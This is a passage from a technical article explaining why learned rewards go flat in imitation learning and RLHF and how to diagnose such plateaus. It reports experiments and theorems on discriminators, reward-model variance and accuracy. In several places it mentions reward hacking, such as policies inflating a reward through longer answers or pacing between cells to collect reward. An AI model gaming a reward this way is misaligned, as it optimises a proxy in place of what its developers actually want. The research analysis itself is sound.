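If the expert and learner never do the same thing, D* is 1 for everything the expert does and 0 for everything the learner does. Ho and Ermon show that, with an optimal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions, apart from an optional entropy term. This divergence has the same maximum value for any two distributions that don't overlap. If the expert stays in cell 10, a learner that stays in cell 1 and one that stays in cell 9 are equally far from the expert by this measure.

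At the other extreme, if the learner matches the expert perfectly, D* equals 1/2 for all behaviour that either produces. A reward frozen at that point is constant over that behaviour, and the formula does not define it elsewhere, so the relearning test can fail because imitation succeeded. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

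A discriminator with more structure can keep the information. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses

D = exp f / (exp f + π)

where π is the learner's known probability of the action and f is the function to learn. When D reaches 1/2 everywhere, f equals log π, which is not constant unless the expert acts at random. Suppose an expert writes the four answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Once the learner matches these, a plain discriminator scores every answer 0.5, while f gives them −0.51, −1.20, −2.41 and −4.61. A new policy trained on f with an entropy bonus would end up with the same four probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show that f recovers the optimal advantage, so it can guide an agent at every step.

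McKinney and colleagues describe earlier work that reused rewards learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues transferred their learned rewards to new agents and environments, and Ni and colleagues found that policies retrained on their learned reward matched the expert.

### How to turn the probability into a reward

Developers commonly use one of three formulas to convert D into a reward, and each loses information in different places.

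| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log(D/(1 − D)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Early in training, the discriminator can often tell nearly everything the learner does from the demonstrations, so D is close to 0. An improvement from 0.001 to 0.01 then raises −log(1 − D) by only 0.009, but raises log D and the log-odds by 2.3 each. When D is close to 1, log D is the one that is nearly flat. The log-odds, in the last column, equal the network's output before the sigmoid, so converting that output into a reward never flattens it. They still provide no guidance if the network gives the same output for everything the learner does.

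The formulas also differ in sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that −log(1 − D) is always positive, which can lead an agent to loop forever instead of finishing its task. The reward log D is always negative. If the discriminator were frozen at 1/2 in a corridor where reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent would avoid the goal under −log(1 − D) and head straight for it under log D, whatever the expert had done. With the log-odds, every step would earn 0, so the agent would have no preference.

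### Experiments with saturated discriminators

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a discriminator can tell a policy's motions from an expert's. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that learns movements from recorded motion. They trained a policy to make a simulated humanoid walk, paused its training after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator. In every case, the discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to almost zero.

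The policy learns poorly because the discriminator's scores are nearly the same for everything it does. The slope of the discriminator with respect to its input also vanished, as an earlier theorem by Arjovsky and Bottou predicts for distributions that don't overlap, but a policy gradient doesn't use that slope.

In normal training, the discriminator gets only a few updates before the policy changes. Diwan and colleagues suggest that these constantly changing inputs may prevent it from perfectly separating the policy's behavior from the demonstrations, but they consider the question open. In practice, AMP works well, and Ho and Ermon's policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated-robot tasks.

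In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a much larger robot policy, with 7 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger one on a simulated pick-and-place task. Before this training, the weaker policy succeeded in 26.2% of test episodes.

| Discriminator | Policy's learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees states and actions; 100 updates per step; reward −log(1 − D) | at most 0.00001 | about 0.998 | 25.4% |
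| Fewer updates and softened labels | at most 0.00001 | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| Sees joint positions only; log-odds reward; weight decay and replay | 0.000002 | about 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same recipe as the row above | 0.00005 | not given | 68.8% |

Reducing the saturation did not help on its own, although the first run looks like a clear case of it. Success rose only with a much higher learning rate for the policy. At the lowest rate, even a method that received the stronger policy's score for every action barely improved, reaching 28.1%, so the policy updates were probably too small for any reward to work well. Zhu and Wang did not try the saturated discriminator with the higher rate, so the experiment doesn't show that saturation was harmless. They tested only one task, and the runs differed in several settings.

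### Smoother discriminators

A gradient penalty penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output, so the score can't jump from 0 to 1 between two similar movements and intermediate behaviour gets intermediate scores. Zhu and Wang added such a penalty to their best discriminator recipe and continued training from the 68.8% checkpoint. The robot then completed the task at some point in 69.1% of episodes, but the share ending in success fell from 46.5% to 41.0%. With 256 test episodes per figure, neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. Making four passes over each batch of experience instead of one raised the two figures to 76.6% and 58.6%. That run trained for longer than the 68.8% checkpoint, so the extra passes may not account for the whole gain.

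Another remedy replaces the classifier's usual loss with a least-squares loss, which trains the output d towards 1 for the expert and −1 for the learner. AMP converts this output into the reward

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²)

This reward equals 1 at d = 1, 0.75 at d = 0, and 0 for every d of −1 or less. A discriminator that matches its targets exactly therefore gives the learner zero reward throughout. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) criticises this loss of information below −1. Its method, WASABI, can use the discriminator's output directly as the reward.

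Diwan and colleagues drop the discriminator. Their method, NEAR, adds random noise of 50 different strengths to the expert's recorded motions and trains a network to estimate how close a noisy sample is to the originals, then uses that estimate as the reward. Strong noise spreads the training samples far from the expert's motions, so the reward still has a slope where an unskilled policy starts. As the policy improves, NEAR switches to weaker noise, which rewards closer imitation. The network finishes training before the policy starts learning, so the reward doesn't become constant when imitation succeeds.

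In six imitation tasks with five runs each, NEAR performed comparably to AMP but not better overall. The average error in body position was the same for walking, at 0.51 metres, and slightly lower with NEAR for running. AMP had the lower error in the other four tasks. The gaps were largest in two tasks with only one recorded motion, where AMP's errors were 0.41 and 0.58 metres and NEAR's were 0.66 and 0.78. NEAR's smoother reward was not enough to offset the other differences between the methods.

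Too little discriminator training causes a different problem. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discriminator to score each token that a language model writes, and warns that with only one update per policy step, the discriminator falls behind the policy. This makes the rewards noisy and open to reward hacking. The method therefore updates the discriminator several times per step, reuses older answers, and clips token rewards to a fixed range. Clipping also creates plateaus. With a range of −2 to 2, for example, every token with D below 0.12 would get the same reward.

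### Success classifiers

For some tasks, showing the finished result is easier than showing the behaviour that leads to it. A success classifier is trained on examples of the goal, such as photographs of a set table, and on examples of other states. Its optimal output has the same form as D*, with the density of goal examples replacing the expert's density. Since goal states and other states rarely overlap, the output approaches 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere as the classifier becomes confident. An agent can learn from this two-valued reward only if it sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

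Using the logarithm of the classifier's output may help. Suppose a classifier in the corridor gives 0.88 in cell 10, 0.12 in cell 9, 0.0025 in cell 8 and 0.00005 in cell 7. The logarithms are −0.1, −2.1, −6.0 and −9.9, which rise steadily towards the goal. But the training loss barely depends on this slope. A classifier that gave 0.00005 in every cell from 1 to 8 would have almost the same loss, and its logarithm would be flat over all eight cells.

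If the "other states" come from the agent's own attempts, the classifier's training data will include goal states under both labels once the agent succeeds often, and its output for those states will fall towards 1/2. Fixed negative examples avoid this, but they leave the classifier untested on new states that the agent finds.

Reinforcement learning can work even with a nearly flat goal reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict a true reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in a small grid and 0 otherwise. The network learned to predict 1 when no goal block was visible, because the agent covers the block on arrival. In a new grid with two goal blocks, one is always visible, so the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for other states. Policies trained on this reward still did almost exactly as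 well as policies trained on the true one. Reaching a goal still earned the most reward, and the agents could reach the goals. The network's shortcut would fail badly if the agent could earn the reward by removing the blocks.

### Ranked demonstrations

Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best restores some of the information that comparisons provide. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced T-REX, which fits a reward that reproduces such a ranking. A constant reward gives demonstrations of equal length the same total reward, so it no longer fits once they are ranked.

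The reward can still be flat where a new agent starts. Suppose three demonstrations all begin in cell 1 and walk right, stopping in cells 4, 7 and 10, and people rank longer walks higher. Each cell has its own reward, initially 0, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the total rewards of the walks. All three walks visit each of cells 1 to 4 once, so those rewards cancel in every comparison and stay at 0. By symmetry, training raises the rewards for cells 5 to 10 by equal amounts. (This calculation does not come from a published paper.) The learned reward therefore has only two values, although people ranked three levels of success. In an episode of fixed length, an agent that reaches cell 5 could collect the full reward by pacing between cells 5 and 6. Adding a demonstration that lingers in cells 1 and 2, ranked last, would lower the rewards for those two cells, so a new agent would earn more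 by leaving them.

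## What flat rewards do to language-model training

A language model can face a flat reward even when the reward function varies widely, because all the answers the model is likely to write may score about the same. In 2023, Razin and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence that this stalls training. They tested their theorem that the policy gradient must be small when the standard deviation of the reward is small.

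### Seven text-generation tasks

The experiments used seven datasets from GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning. The policies were two small pretrained models, GPT-2 for dialogue and film reviews and T5-base for the other five datasets. In six datasets the reward measured how closely an answer matched a reference text, and for the film reviews it came from a learned sentiment classifier. None of the rewards came from human preferences.

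Razin and colleagues picked 5,000 training inputs from each dataset, sampled ten answers to each input from the pretrained model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each input. Three datasets contained many inputs with a reward standard deviation near zero and a poor mean reward: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and, to a lesser degree, CommonGen (writing a sentence under constraints). The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, and all of its likely continuations scored about equally badly.

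They then trained each model in two ways, with PPO (reinforcement learning) and with supervised fine-tuning (imitating reference answers). The table gives the average reward on the training inputs.

| Dataset | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
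| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement learning fell furthest behind imitation on the three datasets with many flat inputs, and did better than imitation on the last three. The same pattern appeared within datasets. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial standard deviation and the size of the change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for imitation. On IMDB it was 0.72 for both, because most of the flat inputs there already had high rewards, which left both methods little room to improve them.

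### Ruling out weak exploration

These correlations don't establish the cause. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so reinforcement learning might fail simply because it samples too few of them to estimate the gradient well. Razin and colleagues therefore built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly.

In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits. During pretraining, each image had five acceptable labels, and the network learned to spread its probability evenly over them. In the second phase, only one label earned a reward of 1, and all others earned −1. For 10% of the images, the rewarded label was not among the original five, so the pretrained network would almost always earn −1 on those images.

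Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those images in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients and 5,000 passes over the data, but it easily did so on the other 90%. Imitation quickly reached the maximum on both groups. The results were similar for a larger network classifying photographs and for a small language model rating the similarity of sentences. They also held when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward did not cause the failure.

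### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Razin and colleagues next tried three common adjustments on the datasets with the most flat inputs. They raised the learning rate, raised the temperature (which makes the model's choice of tokens more random), and added an entropy bonus. These are the average training rewards on NarrativeQA:

| Change to training | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
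| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised fine-tuning first | 0.537 |

Raising the learning rate does not increase the share of each update that comes from inputs with flat rewards. Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus can produce a gradient where there was none, but that gradient is unlikely to point towards better answers because there are so many possible texts.

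After supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual optimization steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward that it reached after full fine-tuning. This brief fine-tuning also considerably reduced the number of flat inputs. But fine-tuning both teaches the model the task and spreads out its rewards, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

### From a small gradient to slow training

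A small gradient at the start does not by itself guarantee slow training, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues ruled this out. They proved that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small too, which keeps the gradient from growing fast. The time that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount therefore satisfies

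time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with answers sampled from the starting policy. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the model's token scores respond to its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to both the learned reward and the true quality of the answers, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much on either.

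The proof gives a stronger bound for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every answer. With a single prompt, a desired gain of γ and a reward whose standard deviation is S,

time ≥ 2(1 − e^(−γ/2)) / S

For a gain of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.001, that is 442 units of time.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its rewards. If it gives four answers, listed from best to worst, rewards of 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0, it ranks every pair correctly. But without a KL penalty, a tabular policy learns exactly 1,000 times more slowly from these rewards than from rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

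Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a reward of 1 and all other answers rewards close to 0, in reverse order. If the correct ranking of four answers is A, B, C, D, the model ranks them A, D, C, B and gets three of the six pairs right. With 1,000 answers, it gets only 0.2% right. The policy still learns to write the good answer, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's starting probability.

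Developers could multiply the small rewards by 1,000, which would work in the example with four answers. But if the plateau covers only the answers that the policy usually writes, the reward may already use its full range. Multiplying also magnifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples, and Razin and colleagues report that scaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

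The theorem does not make accuracy a disadvantage. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory on a real language model, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in variance and accuracy. They first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on example answers. Scores from ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, replaced human judgments and counted as the true reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers per prompt. They used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and about 8,000 to train the policy.

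Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The models differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written both answers. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. For a sixth model, they multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but makes the rewards for different answers to those prompts almost equal. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance.

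| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was then trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The policy sampled two answers per prompt. Each reward model was used for three runs of six epochs, and six epochs amounted to three passes over the prompts.

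Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, which had a lower variance than any of the five learned models. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline because of reward hacking. Accurate rewards also let the policy reach a given true reward while staying closer to its starting point.

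After one epoch, a model's reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.834 with the gain in true reward. For accuracy on the policy's own answers, the correlations were −0.762 and −0.283. The average of the variance and the accuracy on both kinds of answers best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.940.

### How much the correlations can show

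The correlations cover only six reward models. Ranking the five learned ones by variance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's answers, as the table shows. The negative correlations for accuracy therefore come from the sixth model, which is perfectly accurate and flat by construction. The experiment shows that a policy can learn slowly from such a model, but it gives little indication of whether variance or on-policy accuracy matters more among reward models that developers actually train.

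The flattened model is also unusual in that it matches the true reward on half of the prompts and provides almost no signal on the other half. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would largely cancel the factor of 0.001. The comparison used RLOO, which does not divide, so it does not show how harmful this flattening would be under GRPO.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in several versions.

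| Version | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Same, rewards scaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Same, with another model as the true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Same, policy first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

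In most versions, variance predicts the rise in the training reward well, and this rise is what the theorem most directly concerns. Variance correlates much more weakly with the true gain outside the main experiment. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the four smaller-model correlations for variance alone is close to that.

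In the last version, higher variance no longer accompanies higher on-policy accuracy. The model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the second-highest variance, 0.746, but the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers, 56.7%. Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the similarity of the learned models, whose variances all lay between 0.685 and 0.755.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

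Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and one reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first model and extremely slowly from the second, and a policy with the opposite habits learns faster from the second. Razin and colleagues prove a formal version of this in which all the starting policies have the same expected true reward, so none begins with an advantage.

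The test of this idea used four public reward models and six policies of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers. The other rows show the gain in true reward, which ArmoRM again supplies.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
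| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Training with RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the best results for Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version already trained to follow instructions. Some of the other differences are too small to be meaningful. In the last row, for example, all four results lie within the spread between repeated runs.

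All four reward models had much lower reward variance for the Instruct policies. The variances ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.26 to 0.34 for its Instruct version. The training reward also rose less for the Instruct version, as the theory predicts, although a model that has already had this kind of training may have less room to improve.

Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward used in training always rose the most with it. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and for four of the six policies, the true reward rose less with it than with any other model. High variance makes the policy change, but whether the change raises the true reward depends on the reward model's accuracy.

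Average reward variance and average accuracy together don't fully explain the results. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models had the same accuracy on the policy's answers, 70.0%, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance, 0.528 against 0.405. But when Razin and colleagues trained the policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave better results, 0.176 against 0.148 with RLOO and 0.131 against 0.067 with GRPO. With either method, the gap is several times the spread between runs.

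The theory's lower bound on training time covers language models in general, but the theorems that compare reward models assume tabular policies, and all of the theorems assume exact gradients. The largest reward model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and every experiment used a reward model in place of people.

### Tests by other groups

Several later studies confirm that accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a poor guide to training results, though they often point to causes other than variance. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark above, includes PPO runs with different reward models. Four reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on a set of downstream tests. Reward models that were off-policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt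 did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several answers, but did worse in PPO. This fits the argument that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, but does not isolate variance as the cause.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a larger test, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while with the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable.

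Another explanation is that a reward model may choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out a rationale before giving their verdict. On one benchmark, the models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was only 0.366, compared with 0.947 for a score that also judged the rationale. The correlation for accuracy was low partly because the accuracies varied so little.

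*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of flatness. It compares two ways of turning a language model's judgement into a reward while training Qwen3-1.7B, and checks every sampled answer against an answer key. On the policy's own answers, the new reward had about half the calibration error of the older one (0.074 against 0.141), and it showed no sign of reward hacking. The policy improved less than these results would suggest, because both rewards gave the policy almost no usable signal on some groups of answers.

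### Variance from useful differences and from noise

Other researchers have taken the 2025 theorems as a reason to increase reward variance. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports better performance and faster convergence. It presents training time as inversely proportional to the variance. But the theorem gives only a minimum time, which grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a large variance removes one obstacle to fast training but doesn't guarantee it.

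Noise that doesn't depend on the answer also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every answer's reward on average. If it speeds up training, it must do so in some other way, such as by interacting with the normalisation in GRPO or making the policy explore more.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a case of high reward variance without much learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the rewards fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 as small language models settled on correct solutions. On the harder MATH problems, the standard deviation stayed high for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper's interpretation is that they were guessing. But the standard deviation was measured over whole batches, so it combines differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts.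 Only differences between answers to the same prompt drive the policy gradient.

Averaging rubric scores can unintentionally reduce the variance of the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks for each answer, and developers usually average the scores into one reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves that the average varies less than the separate scores unless they are perfectly correlated, although if the variances are unequal, the average can vary more than the least variable score. With four equally weighted scores of equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the average has 62.5% of the variance of a single score. This reduction is not necessarily a loss, because averaging may hide useful distinctions but also reduces independent errors. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts rather than the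 form of the reward, using the spread of rubric scores across the policy's answers to judge whether the policy can learn from a prompt.

### Which errors slow a policy down

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), including Razin, extend the argument beyond overall variance by asking which mistakes in a reward model hurt the policy. Their theory assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and a policy that scores each answer as a weighted sum of its features.

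Two kinds of reward error usually do little harm. If an answer is very unlikely under the starting policy, a wrong reward for it has a negligible effect for a long time, even with exact gradients. If an answer's wrong reward is below the policy's starting average reward, training generally makes the answer less likely, which is harmless unless the answer is one of the best.

A reward model's mistake can even help if it lowers the reward of a mediocre answer that the policy already writes often. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, and the policy writes them with probabilities of 1%, 49%, 25% and 25%. The average reward is 0.353. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient is 0.170 for B and 0.006 for A. B's logit rises so much faster than A's that the probability of A, the best answer, falls at first. If the reward model wrongly gives B a reward of 0, the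 gradient for A becomes 0.010 and the gradient for B turns slightly negative, so the probability of A rises from the start.

The mistaken reward also has the lower variance, about 0.01 against 0.13, so the reward with the higher variance under the starting policy is not always the better one to train on. The correct reward changes the policy sooner, but it makes the policy write B more often. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can hold a policy in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Once the policy almost always writes B, nearly all of its answers earn the same reward, so the variance falls close to zero even though the reward function has not changed.

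Versions of accuracy based on the theory give more weight to harmful ranking errors. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen language models, they usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but in some cases the correlation was still weak.

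## How to see a plateau in a learned reward

When training stalls, the average reward curve flattens in much the same way whether the reward function is constant, the policy is stuck on a plateau or the learning rate is too low. Plotting the reward function itself can distinguish these cases, but most of these plots can also hide a plateau or show one that isn't there.

### A histogram for each prompt

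You can see a plateau by sampling about 100 answers to one prompt from the current policy and drawing a histogram of their scores, then doing the same for a few dozen other prompts on the same horizontal axis. On a plateau, nearly all the answers to a prompt fall into one narrow bar. A two-valued reward produces two bars, and a policy can learn from them if each contains a fair share of the answers.

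Pooling scores from different prompts into a single histogram hides plateaus. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt at about 5 and every answer to another at about −5, the pooled scores have a standard deviation of 5, yet the policy can learn almost nothing from either prompt. This can easily happen because judges compare answers to the same prompt, and those comparisons don't determine each prompt's overall score level.

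The width of a histogram also depends on the reward model's units. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. ArmoRM, which ranks pairs well and served as the true reward in the Pythia experiment, had the lowest variance. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so models need a common scale before their variances can be compared. One way to get a common scale is to divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation over the same broad set of answers.

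A particular policy can be on a plateau even when the histogram over the whole vocabulary is wide. Most tokens are word fragments, pieces of code or words in other languages, which a policy would rarely give as an answer. The few words it uses might all score about the same.

Rounding can create ties. The scores that Christian and colleagues list for one model are all multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8, and multiples of 1/16 between −8 and −16. These are the spacings of numbers in those ranges in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Near −30, where another of the ten models has its average score, the spacing is 1/8, so two answers whose rewards differ by less than that can get the same score. The overall level of a reward is arbitrary in theory, but this format rounds rewards more coarsely when they are far from zero.

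### Mean against standard deviation

You can check thousands of prompts at once by plotting one point per prompt, with the mean reward of the policy's answers on one axis and the standard deviation of those rewards on the other. A plateau is harmful where both the standard deviation and the mean are low. If the standard deviation is low but the mean is close to the maximum, the policy has little left to learn on that prompt.

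Razin and colleagues made such a plot in 2023 from ten answers per prompt. To summarise each dataset in one number, they removed prompts with a mean reward above 0.9 and took the 10th percentile of the remaining standard deviations. Reinforcement learning fell further behind imitation on datasets where this number was lower.

Unlike their rewards, the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no known maximum, so a mean of 2 could be good or bad. The horizontal axis can instead show how far the policy's mean score falls below the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, such as one written by a person.

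Ten answers are enough to find prompts that may be flat, but not to confirm that they are. If the policy writes a good answer 1% of the time and all its other answers score the same, ten samples will miss the good answer 90% of the time, and their scores will have a standard deviation of zero. A hundred samples will still miss it 37% of the time.

### Margins on two kinds of pairs

A reward model may give very different rewards to the two answers in a training pair but almost the same reward to different answers from the policy. One way to check is to compare two histograms of the absolute margin on the same axes, one for the training pairs and one for pairs of answers that the current policy writes to the same prompt. Training margins of around 5 and on-policy margins of around 0.05 suggest a plateau where the policy is. The second histogram also gives the reward variance, which is exactly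 half the average squared margin between two independently sampled answers.

Even a perfect reward can have smaller margins on-policy than on its training pairs, because the training pairs often come from several language models of different quality. To find out whether the on-policy margins are too small, you can ask several people to judge some of the on-policy pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.05 means that about 51% of judges should prefer the higher-scoring answer. If 80% prefer it, the margin should be about 1.4.

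The plot also goes out of date as the policy changes, so a reward model can pass this check at the start of training and fail it later. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this with a task in which each action is a point in a plane. They plot the true and learned rewards side by side, with circles containing 99% of each policy's actions. The reward model is accurate for pairs from the policy that supplied its training data but inaccurate for pairs from a later policy, and ordinary training stalls early.

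Unlabelled margins show how much the reward varies but not whether it varies in the right direction. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that over-optimisation of a reward is hard to detect without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring.

### Heatmaps over states

In a small control task, one can divide the states into a grid and colour each cell by its reward. A plateau appears as an area of uniform colour. Marking how often the policy visits each cell shows whether the area matters for training.

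The colour scale can hide a slope. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) maps a reward that changes during training in a two-dimensional box. After 4,000 to 8,000 steps, the reward is fairly flat near the goal and slopes only further away. By 20,000 steps it is steep near the goal again, and the reward in the far corner has changed from −1.6 to −107. If the earlier and later maps shared one scale of 256 colours from −107 to 0, each colour would cover 0.42 units, and everything between −1.6 and 0 would be shown in about four colours. Giving each map its own scale could make a constant reward look sloped, because tiny random variations would fill the whole range of colours.

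Smoothing a reward map can make a step look like a slope. In the corridor with a reward of 0 up to cell 5 and 1 from cell 6, averaging each cell with its two neighbours gives 0.33 in cell 5 and 0.67 in cell 6. The agent still receives 0 in cell 5 and 1 in cell 6.

*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) slightly smooths the rewards learned for mazes, then checks whether the highest value lies within one cell of the true goal. This is a reasonable test of whether the reward has identified the goal, but a reward with a single spike at the goal and the same value everywhere else would also pass.

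### Why a raw heatmap can deceive

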